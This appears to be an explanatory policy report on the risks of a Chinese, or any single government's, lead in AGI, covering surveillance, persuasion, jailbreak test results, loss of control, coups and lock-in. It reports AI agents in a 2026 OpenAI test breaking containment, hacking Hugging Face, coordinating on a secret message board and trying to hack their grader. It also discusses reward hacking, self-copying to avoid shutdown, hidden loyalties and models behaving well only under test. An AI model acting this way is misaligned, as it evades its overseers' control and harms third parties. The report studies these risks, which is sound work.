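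Models from other countries have slants too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) found differences between models from different regions and also among American models. Chinese state media can affect models built elsewhere, because its articles are among the web pages that developers train on. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites an experiment in which further training on such articles made models more favourable to China's government. China is unusual in that its law specifies which opinions companies must avoid.

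### Surveillance in Xinjiang and abroad

The best-documented example of Chinese mass surveillance is in Xinjiang, a region in the far west where most people belonged to Muslim minorities such as the Uyghurs when the campaign began. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines camera footage, phone data, checkpoint records and notes from home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity, giving up their smartphones or avoiding the front door.

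According to leaked police documents, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and arrested 706. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing says the centres taught job skills and prevented terrorism, and that it has closed them.

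This system used simple rules and large numbers of police officers, who visited homes and typed in what they saw. Newer AI could do much more of this work. Remler describes a leaked dataset from a server linked to the Chinese company Baidu. It contains prompts for a model to sort online posts into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring", with political, social and military posts as the highest priority.

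There is some evidence that surveillance suppresses protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after protests, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

Chinese companies have sold surveillance systems to dozens of countries. Ecuador bought a national camera network from Huawei and a Chinese state company, and reporters later found that Ecuador's intelligence agency also received the footage. Police in Uganda used a Huawei camera system to find people who took part in opposition protests in 2020. The companies often sell these systems as a way to fight crime, but the results have been mixed. Huawei credited its cameras with a large fall in crime in Kenya's biggest cities, but police figures showed a smaller fall and then a rise.

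Anthropic says that these exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese facial-recognition AI in years of unrest, and that their political institutions tended to get worse at the same time. These governments did not show the same preference for American AI. This doesn't prove that the technology caused the decline, because a government that is already becoming more repressive would want to buy it. But the findings suggest that the people most at risk from Chinese surveillance technology abroad are often at risk from their own rulers, who can buy it whether or not China leads in AI.

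Beijing also pressures critics who live abroad. In 2023, the Hong Kong police offered rewards of HK$1 million for each of eight exiled activists, and then questioned some of their relatives. A campaign like this takes staff who know each person's language, friends and family, and AI can already do some of that work. According to leaked documents described by Remler, GoLaxy, a Beijing company with military and intelligence clients, used DeepSeek to build psychological profiles and invent online personas for campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

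Reading what critics write is now very cheap. If a million people each write 10,000 words a day, they produce about 13 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 30 cents per million tokens, a government could have a model read all of it for about $4,000 a day. Obtaining private messages is harder, because it requires hacking, a cooperative company or a network that China already runs. Dependence on Chinese technology could make surveillance worse by making those messages easier to obtain.

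China could use an AGI to link anonymous accounts to real people, work out which relative, employer or debt could best be used to pressure each person, and then write to all of these people at once. Nobody has demonstrated this on a large scale. The danger would be greatest in countries whose police would not protect exiles from Chinese pressure.

### Whether AI can change people's minds

Two experiments from 2026 give very different impressions of how persuasive AI is. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did. It was also almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

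In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after one openly persuasive conversation.

The results are compatible if AI persuades best when it can argue at length with someone who is paying attention. Chinese models that people use for ordinary work would then be somewhat less worrying, since their slant resembles the hidden persuasion that barely worked. But the chatbot argued about a policy on which people already had an opinion. A student who asks what happened in Xinjiang may not have one yet, and may simply believe the answer. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* cites separate experimental evidence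 that state media can improve foreigners' view of a government's competence and legitimacy.

Open persuasion seems the greater danger if a government can get people to listen. Chinese groups have tried to influence foreign audiences with AI, but the known cases mostly show little success. Remler reports that OpenAI banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement after its user tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The user's requests suggested an ongoing operation with thousands of coordinated accounts. As with the hacking campaign that used Anthropic's model, OpenAI could step in only because the user had chosen an American model.

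A government using AGI to persuade people would still need a way to reach them. It could use fake accounts, which platforms can delete, or an assistant that people already trust and use every day. Control of a popular assistant would be especially valuable during an election or a crisis, when the government could switch overnight from slightly slanting the assistant's answers to having it argue openly for the government's position.

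### Why buyers in poorer countries may still want Chinese AI

For many countries, the alternative to Chinese AI is worse AI or none. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models, the three most popular models in early 2026 were all Chinese, and Remler says some cost up to 17 times less than American ones. List prices can mislead, because a weaker model may need more attempts. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35 percent less. But on five of seven benchmarks, CAISI found the newer DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most economical American model it tested. Across all seven, V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

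A model's size matters as much as its price. Alibaba's Qwen3 family includes models small enough to run on a phone, whereas the smallest version of OpenAI's open-weight model needs a powerful computer. A rural clinic with unreliable internet could use a small model on a phone to translate instructions for a patient. A local university could train the model further in a language that large companies neglect, without asking anyone's permission or sending patients' records abroad. The model won't discuss Tiananmen Square, which matters little to the clinic but would make it a poor choice for a newsroom or a history class.

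DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to CAISI, but a tax office or farm adviser would seldom notice the difference. The better American models are usually closed, so buyers lose access if the company or the US government withdraws them. Washington has also restricted sales of advanced chips to many countries. A free Chinese model can therefore look less risky to buyers in Nairobi or Jakarta.

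Having two suppliers also gives these countries some bargaining power. A ministry that can credibly threaten to switch will get a better price and fewer conditions from either side. If China alone had AGI, that threat would stop working. The ministry could keep its old downloaded model, but its country would be competing with neighbours that had accepted Beijing's terms for the new one.

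## Loss of control over an AGI built in China

An AGI built in China could also harm other countries by disobeying Beijing. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct the systems. If this happened in a Chinese laboratory, the government's intentions toward other countries would hardly matter, because no official or engineer would be deciding what the AI did.

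### How an escape would cross borders

A model is a set of files that can run on any suitable computers. An AI trying to keep its makers from switching it off could copy itself to rented or hacked servers, steal money to pay for more, and keep running after the laboratory shut down its own machines. Most of the world's AI computing power is outside China, so an AI that escaped in China would have good reason to copy itself abroad. Governments would then have to find copies in many countries at once, and some could keep running if even one country failed to find those on its territory.

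Other countries can threaten or bargain with a government that attacks them with AI, because it has cities and trade to lose. Nuclear weapons may deter China's leaders, but they would not deter an escaped AGI running on servers in fifty countries, and an alliance with the United States would give little protection against it either. However, China would probably be among the first victims, which gives Beijing a reason to prevent an escape that it does not have for holding back an AI that does what it wants.

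Criminals and terrorists could also misuse a Chinese model that helps anyone who asks. Unlike in a loss of control, a person chooses the target and the model follows instructions. Training the model to refuse harmful requests, or keeping its weights private, makes misuse harder but does little to stop an AI that escapes human control without being told to. Publishing weights can make both problems worse, because developers cannot recall the copies if they later find that the model behaves dangerously. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models.

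### What Chinese laboratories publish

Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations, and none had published evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A laboratory may test its models without publishing the results, but outsiders cannot check those tests, though Chinese companies already have to pass a government security assessment before they release a model.

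The count is also becoming outdated, as several companies have done more since. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *AI Safety in China*, a series of briefings by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covered ByteDance's new safety department and Moonshot's curbs on using Kimi for cyberattacks, both in October 2026. It also covered DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, which bears more directly on control than the other steps. In reward hacking, an AI gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

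Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes voluntary safety commitments made by seventeen Chinese companies. But visitors to Shanghai's World AI Conference in July found that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as complying with rules, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). If so, whether the laboratories guard against loss of control depends largely on whether the rules cover it.

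### What refusal tests measure

The most quoted comparison of Chinese and American safeguards comes from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, which also included the DeepSeek hijacking tests. CAISI sent models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

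Anthropic says the pattern has continued, citing an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse CBRN-related requests far more often than leading American models did. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes, covers the hacking ability of Moonshot's next model, so it does not directly update the K2.5 result.

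In 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every harmful request that testers made directly. But even low-skill attackers got through 98 to 100 percent of the time when they used jailbreaks. One jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model still worked without changes.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI tested it in July. CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious hacking requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with that jailbreak, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved building attacks on a web browser, without saying that the purpose was malicious, GLM-5.2 never refused. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

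As in CAISI's hijacking tests, the American models ran with their companies' extra filters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any that Z.ai might add to its own service. The results fairly reflect what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, but they are a less fair comparison of how well the two countries' developers train their models.

American safeguards fail too. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 percent. A safeguard that blocks most single attempts can therefore still fail against a persistent attacker.

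None of these numbers measures control directly. A model that complies with 94 percent of malicious requests is too obedient to its users, whereas the worry about control is that an AI will pursue something that neither its user nor its developer asked for, perhaps while hiding it. Whether a model refuses questions about nerve gas doesn't show whether it would try to escape from a laboratory. To learn about control, testers have to give a model a chance to cheat, copy itself or resist shutdown with no sign that it is being watched, and then see whether the developer notices and can stop it.

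Refusal tests give some indirect evidence about the risk of loss of control. They show how much work a developer has put into shaping a model's behaviour, and whether that behaviour withstands attempts to break it. A laboratory that leaves a known jailbreak unfixed may be careless about other things. But safeguards against misuse can improve while safety against loss of control stagnates. Concordia AI reported this pattern across frontier models in May 2026.

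### The escape from OpenAI's test

The most serious known containment failure happened at an American company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could find and exploit software flaws. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) describes the incident in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for AI that might get out of control?"), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to measure their full ability, but still barred them from the internet. The models used a flaw to get online anyway. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, might hold material from the test, and broke into its servers.

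Thousands of agents took part. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board and kept coordinating after they had found the answers. Amodei adds that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

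The damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months of that September essay, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, which he used to argue for slower development. The incident is stronger evidence. It shows that agents can leave a test environment and attack an unconnected company, which could as easily have been in another country.

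The OpenAI breakout also shows that refusal scores are a poor guide to whether developers can control a model. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the American models that, as a group, did far better than DeepSeek in CAISI's 2025 evaluation. Less than a year later, newer OpenAI models broke out of containment. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed their restrictions, so this was not a failure of the safeguards on the models it releases to the public. But developers in any country have to relax those restrictions to find out what a model can do, so they need containment that works without them.

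The incident does not show that American laboratories are more careless than Chinese ones, because the American laboratories' models are stronger, which gives them a better chance of escaping, and others are more likely to find out when they do. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and OpenAI later published its own investigation alongside two outside reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). The outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that METR's review covered a specific set of questions rather than fully investigating the causes.

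These accounts include no comparable disclosure by a Chinese laboratory. Similar incidents may not have happened in China, or laboratories may have missed them or kept them quiet.

### Whether the party would catch a disobedient AI

Some people who fear an escaped AI think a Chinese lead might be safer than it looks, drawing on comments by Victor Shih, an expert on China's political system, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. They argue that the Communist Party tolerates no rival centre of power, and that a data centre full of AI systems that think better than its officials could become one. The party therefore has a strong reason to watch for a disobedient AI, and could put officials in laboratories and ministries to do so. On this argument, the party would be more careful with AI because of the same preoccupation with staying in power that makes it dangerous to dissidents.

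The party also has the means to shut down an AI laboratory quickly. In November 2020, regulators stopped the record share sale of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the government cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months. An American president who wanted to close a leading laboratory overnight would probably face lawsuits and a fight in Congress. Beijing has also accepted slower AI progress for the sake of other goals, for example by turning away Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chipmakers.

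But the party can only stop a danger it knows about, and its officials have reasons to hide bad news. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual diseases straight to Beijing, so that local officials could not suppress the reports. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local health officials kept cases out of the system anyway. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. Beijing sealed off the city of 11 million people on 23 January 2020.

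The government was slow to learn what was happening and then acted with great force. With a fast-moving AI, several lost weeks could matter more than any later crackdown. An official posted to a laboratory might depend on its success for promotion. An engineer who saw something alarming would have to report it to superiors who might not want to hear it, and going to the press would be much riskier than it would be for an American engineer.

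State-linked AI testing already shows some of this reluctance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, found high risks in Chinese models but mostly left the models' names out of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). In 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. A voluntary scheme is more likely to attract companies that expect to do well.

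The officials might also fail to notice an AI that is secretly working toward a goal of its own. Chinese regulators concentrate on what models say, according to Asia Society, and such an AI could still give the answers censors want about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square.

Some of the difficulty of controlling an AGI would exist under any government. A person who took ten seconds to read each of the 70,000 messages between OpenAI's agents would need almost five working weeks to finish. Overseers therefore have to use other AI systems to monitor AI, and those systems may miss problems or fail in the same way as the ones they monitor. A capable model may also behave well because the situation looks like a test. The party's desire for control gives it a reason to solve these problems, but its engineers would still have to work out how.

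The argument seems right about motive and about the power to shut a laboratory down, but it is much weaker on detection, which has to happen before any shutdown.

### Chinese warnings and rules

Chinese officials have begun to discuss the danger more openly. In July 2026, Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" over AI in a speech at the World AI Conference. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls this Xi's first known mention of the risk for AI specifically, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders mean the same thing by the phrase as AI safety researchers do.

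Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) went further that November in a Qiushi essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), writing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warns that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The essay adds that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

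*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay does not call for slowing down, and some people may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The warning is also a small part of the essay, which spends more time on the gap between rich and poor countries, conflicting national rules, and foreign export controls.

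Both articles also serve Beijing's case against Washington. Zhong Yan presents the OpenAI incident as the result of an American approach that puts the market ahead of safety. Qing Yuan accuses unnamed countries of treating AI too much as a security matter and shutting poorer countries out. The concern may still be sincere, since a government can believe a warning and also use it against a rival. The requirements that Chinese laboratories must meet are better evidence of how seriously Beijing takes it.

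China's rules have moved in the same direction. Its first AI Safety Governance Framework mentioned, as an extreme case, AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) describes that version as more like a declaration of goals and principles. A second version followed in September 2025 and a third in September 2026. Also in September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. In April 2026, ten government bodies ordered companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees that review projects in advance, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

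A committee inside a company can catch careless experiments, but its members work for the organisation whose projects they review. Official priorities have also been slow to change. A CAICT report from November 2025 gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Chinese laboratories are openly pursuing AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

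### Racing and nationality

Nobody has shown that a Chinese AGI would be more likely to escape than an American one of the same ability. American laboratories have published more safety work than Chinese ones, and their models have usually been harder to misuse, which gives some reason to expect more care from them. However, the worst documented escape so far involved an American model.

Competition could matter more than these differences. Anthropic argues that if Chinese and American laboratories are closely matched, both will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to impose safety rules. It therefore argues for a large American lead. One of China's seven most senior officials also warned against unrestrained AI competition, at Davos in January 2025.

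In this made-up example, a Chinese laboratory is three times as likely as an American one to lose control of its first AGI, and rushing makes either four times as likely to do so.

| Chance of losing control | With time for testing | In a rush |
|---|---|---|
| **American laboratory** | 2% | 8% |
| **Chinese laboratory** | 6% | 24% |

If rushing raises the risk of losing control more than being built in China does, a rushed American laboratory is more dangerous than a Chinese one that takes its time. The Chinese laboratory would be more dangerous if, for example, being built in China raised the risk fourfold and rushing raised it threefold. Nobody has measured either effect.

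Holding China back may not remove the pressure to rush. A large lead could give American laboratories more time for safety work, if they chose to use it. But a Chinese laboratory that is short of chips has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one, and Asia Society raises the possibility that chip limits reduce safety testing.

The two dangers would probably occur together if China took the lead. With the United States close behind, the Chinese laboratory would have little time to spare. Beijing might also make the project secret, which would end the outside testing that open weights now allow. An American project that went secret to stay ahead of China would also lose much of its outside scrutiny.

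## Why control by any one government would threaten the others

If a laboratory built AGI, kept it under control and let its government direct it, people in other countries would depend heavily on what that government chose to do. Much of the danger would exist whichever government it was. Five arguments support this view. They depend on the government having a lead so large that other countries could not easily resist it, which may never happen.

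| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountability** | Decisions about AGI would affect people everywhere. At most, a government answers to its own citizens. | Foreigners could not correct decisions that harmed them. |
| **Non-domination** | Living under someone's unchecked power is a loss of freedom, even if they are kind. A large enough lead would give a government that power over foreigners. | Foreigners would be less free however well the government behaved. |
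| **Commitment** | Others can rely on a promise only if breaking it would cost something. An overwhelmingly strong state could break its promises at little cost. | Weaker countries could not rely on its promises. |
| **Coups** | Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Obedient AGI could replace them. | A small group could take over the country that won. |
| **Lock-in** | Regimes end because rulers die, followers rebel or rivals overtake them. AGI could prevent all three. | A bad world order could become permanent. |

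### No vote, court or appeal abroad

In March 1946, the US Navy moved the 167 people of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, to another atoll so it could test atomic bombs on Bikini. American forces had captured the islands from Japan two years earlier, and the islanders could not vote in American elections. Some went back in the early 1970s, after the US government judged the atoll safe. It moved them out again in 1978 because they had absorbed too much radiation from local food.

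American law gives foreigners less protection than citizens. Intelligence agencies may collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person, but may not target Americans this way. International courts are little help because they cannot enforce their rulings against a great power. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China likewise rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

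A leading country's courts and voters sometimes protect foreigners. In 2008, for example, the US Supreme Court let foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention in American courts. But these protections depend on the country's own laws and voters, and both can change. Foreigners usually get more protection from their own governments, which can retaliate, refuse to trade or side with a rival. Every powerful state already has limited accountability to foreigners, and this becomes a much more serious problem if AGI makes those responses useless.

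Even an AGI that perfectly followed its government's wishes could threaten other countries, because it would give foreigners' interests only as much weight as the government did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

### Freedom under a kind master

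Some philosophers think other countries would lose something even if the leading country treated them well. The idea comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates it with a slave whose master mostly leaves his slaves alone. The slave learns to read the master's moods and gets into trouble less and less. If freedom only meant being left alone, this slave would be getting freer. Many people find that absurd, because the master can still do anything to the slave.

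The same reasoning applies to colonies. In 1769, the English writer Joseph Priestley argued that the American colonists were in servitude even though Britain governed them lightly, because if the English could make them pay one penny, the English could also make them pay their last.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines domination as another agent's power to interfere in a person's choices more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions dominates them even while letting them speak freely. This is true even if the workers don't know about the power. So if a government secretly had a model that could shut down any power grid in the world, it would dominate people abroad before they found out.

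Critics say Pettit's concern about unchecked power is just a complicated way of describing the risk of interference. They see little to complain about if the leader is very unlikely to harm anyone. Pettit replies that someone with an exceptionally kind master still has a master. But even on the critics' view, unchecked power is a problem if it lasts long enough. If a kind government has a 1 percent chance each year of turning hostile, it has about a 40 percent chance of doing so within 50 years.

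Pettit holds that people need enough security to deal with others as equals, without good reason to fear them or defer to them. This does not require equal power or complete protection, so his argument does not condemn every difference in power, even though powerful states can already ruin small ones. Luxembourg could never defeat Germany, but it has little reason to fear Germany, because European law, a shared alliance and the likely reaction of other states protect it. A country facing the only government with AGI might have no comparable protection.

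Pettit is replying to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper wrong is for one person to rank beneath another. Kolodny holds that a person can rank beneath only another individual, not a collective body. On that view, it is hard to say what a foreign state would be doing wrong merely by having power over people. Pettit's account fits international politics better because it allows that governments and other groups can dominate people.

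Many countries have rulers who already dominate their own people. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, argues that whoever dominates a state, even a dictatorship, also dominates its people, because it takes away their power to decide how they are governed. Gädeke is responding to Pettit, who has argued that only states that represent their people can claim a right not to be dominated by other states. Gädeke also denies that greater freedom for individuals could make up for this domination. A foreign power that removed a dictator might well make daily life freer, but the people could not then choose a constitution that the foreign power disliked.

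### Promises that others could not rely on

A country with a decisive lead could promise to leave the others alone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's proposal for such a deal in *Situational Awareness*. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on developing superintelligence themselves.

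James Fearon explained the difficulty with such deals, known as the commitment problem, in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. When power is shifting, the side getting stronger may be unable to make a believable promise about how it will behave later.

Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100 a year. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning all of it, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 a year from the war. The follower therefore expects 40 a year from fighting and would accept a peaceful deal that gave it 45. The leader would keep 55, which is also better than fighting. If the leader then builds AGI, and the follower's chance of winning a war drops to 10 percent, the follower would expect nothing from fighting, so the leader could stop giving it the 45. A follower that expects this may prefer to fight now, although both countries would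 be better off if the leader could guarantee the 45 forever.

A strong state might keep a promise out of principle, or to protect its reputation with countries whose help it still needs. But if AGI replaced the foreign workers, suppliers and soldiers it relied on, it would need less help, and its reputation would matter less. That would make Aschenbrenner's deal the hardest to trust, because the United States would offer it only after the other countries had lost the power to enforce it.

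AGI might also offer a partial solution. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could let countries make binding commitments, and Davidson suggests in an essay for Forethought that members of a winning bloc might use it to guarantee they never split. The leader would have to bind itself before other countries lost the ability to refuse its terms.

### Rulers who no longer need people

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers avoided using force, lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and enough refusals can stop them.

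In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people seize power without needing the cooperation of many others. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside a laboratory could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which those systems could pass on to the models they helped to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to do the work of an enormous staff of strategists and hackers.

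AGI could also make rulers less dependent on taxpayers. Political scientists have long argued that governments with large oil revenues can ignore their citizens, though later studies dispute how much oil is to blame. A government that owned the AGI doing most of a country's work could be in a similar position. Norway is an exception, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A country with strong institutions might therefore stay democratic after AGI arrives, but Norway's government still needed human soldiers and officials, and a government with AGI might not.

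A democracy could win the race, sign treaties, and then fall to a small group that ignored those treaties. That group might also be more dangerous to other countries than the democracy was. Forethought's essay points out that if obedient AI ran the government and much of the economy, the group could keep technology from spreading abroad more easily than a government that had to satisfy its companies and voters.

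A takeover of this kind requires AI that obeys unlawful orders and armed forces that already depend on machines. Automating an army would probably take years, during which a legislature could require military AI to follow the law rather than any one person, and independent experts could check models for hidden loyalties. If only one laboratory had AI that was very capable at hacking and strategy, there might be much less time for these safeguards. In an autocracy, where one person may already hold most of the power, the main change would be that generals and party officials could no longer remove the ruler.

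### How a world order could become permanent

Powerful regimes have ended because rulers died, their successors wanted something different, officers rebelled, or a rival state got ahead. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AGI might remove these causes. An AI that enforces a set of laws does not age, and its owners can store exact copies of it. If its goals seem to have drifted, they can compare it with the stored copies and replace it.

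Keeping the stored copies intact is a familiar engineering problem. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in a particular bit, and the system always goes with the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that an institution built on such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it could defend itself against every outside threat.

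*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside. It could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form. With good enough surveillance and mind control, a singleton might last forever, because nobody inside could organise against it. But some technologies, such as better encryption, might make a centralised singleton harder to set up.

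All this concerns what might be possible, and even people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about the case for it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's argument that this century could be the most important in history, and calls the blog's main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in*, which came out later, gives much more of the reasoning but still has to assume that developers can give AI precise goals and that no outside power can interfere.

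Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race could stay stable internally. A split among its rulers could end its dominance, though perhaps through a war fought with very dangerous weapons.

The argument would still hold if an oppressive world order lasted 200 years rather than millions. That is almost three times as long as the Soviet Union lasted, and people living under such an order could not escape to another country.

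### What the United States did with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. That period is the closest historical example of one government alone controlling a decisive new weapon. The United States used two nuclear bombs against Japan in August 1945, killing more than 100,000 people, and has not used one in war since.

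Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly to stop other countries from getting the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic programme of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Harry Truman did neither. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States and Britain supplied the city by air. Truman also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, which looked like a nuclear threat, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

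Part of the explanation is that the American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. The country could have destroyed several Soviet cities but probably could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. Shortly before the Soviet test, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

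The United States also treated an ally badly. British scientists had worked on the atomic bomb, and Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed that their countries would keep cooperating after the war. They had also agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In 1946, Congress banned the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain. Most members did not know about the agreements. In 1948, Britain gave up its say over American use of the bomb. It built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

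#### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onward. Inspectors would look for secret projects, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

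A few days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which every country would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any it had, and arrangements for control would follow. It also insisted on keeping its veto. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission supported the American approach in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not agree to it.

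Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, and to trust the Americans to give those bombs up later. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini during the negotiations, which probably made agreement harder.

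The commitment problem may not have been decisive. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might have rejected any plan that let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, even a better-designed one.

#### How far the comparison carries to AGI

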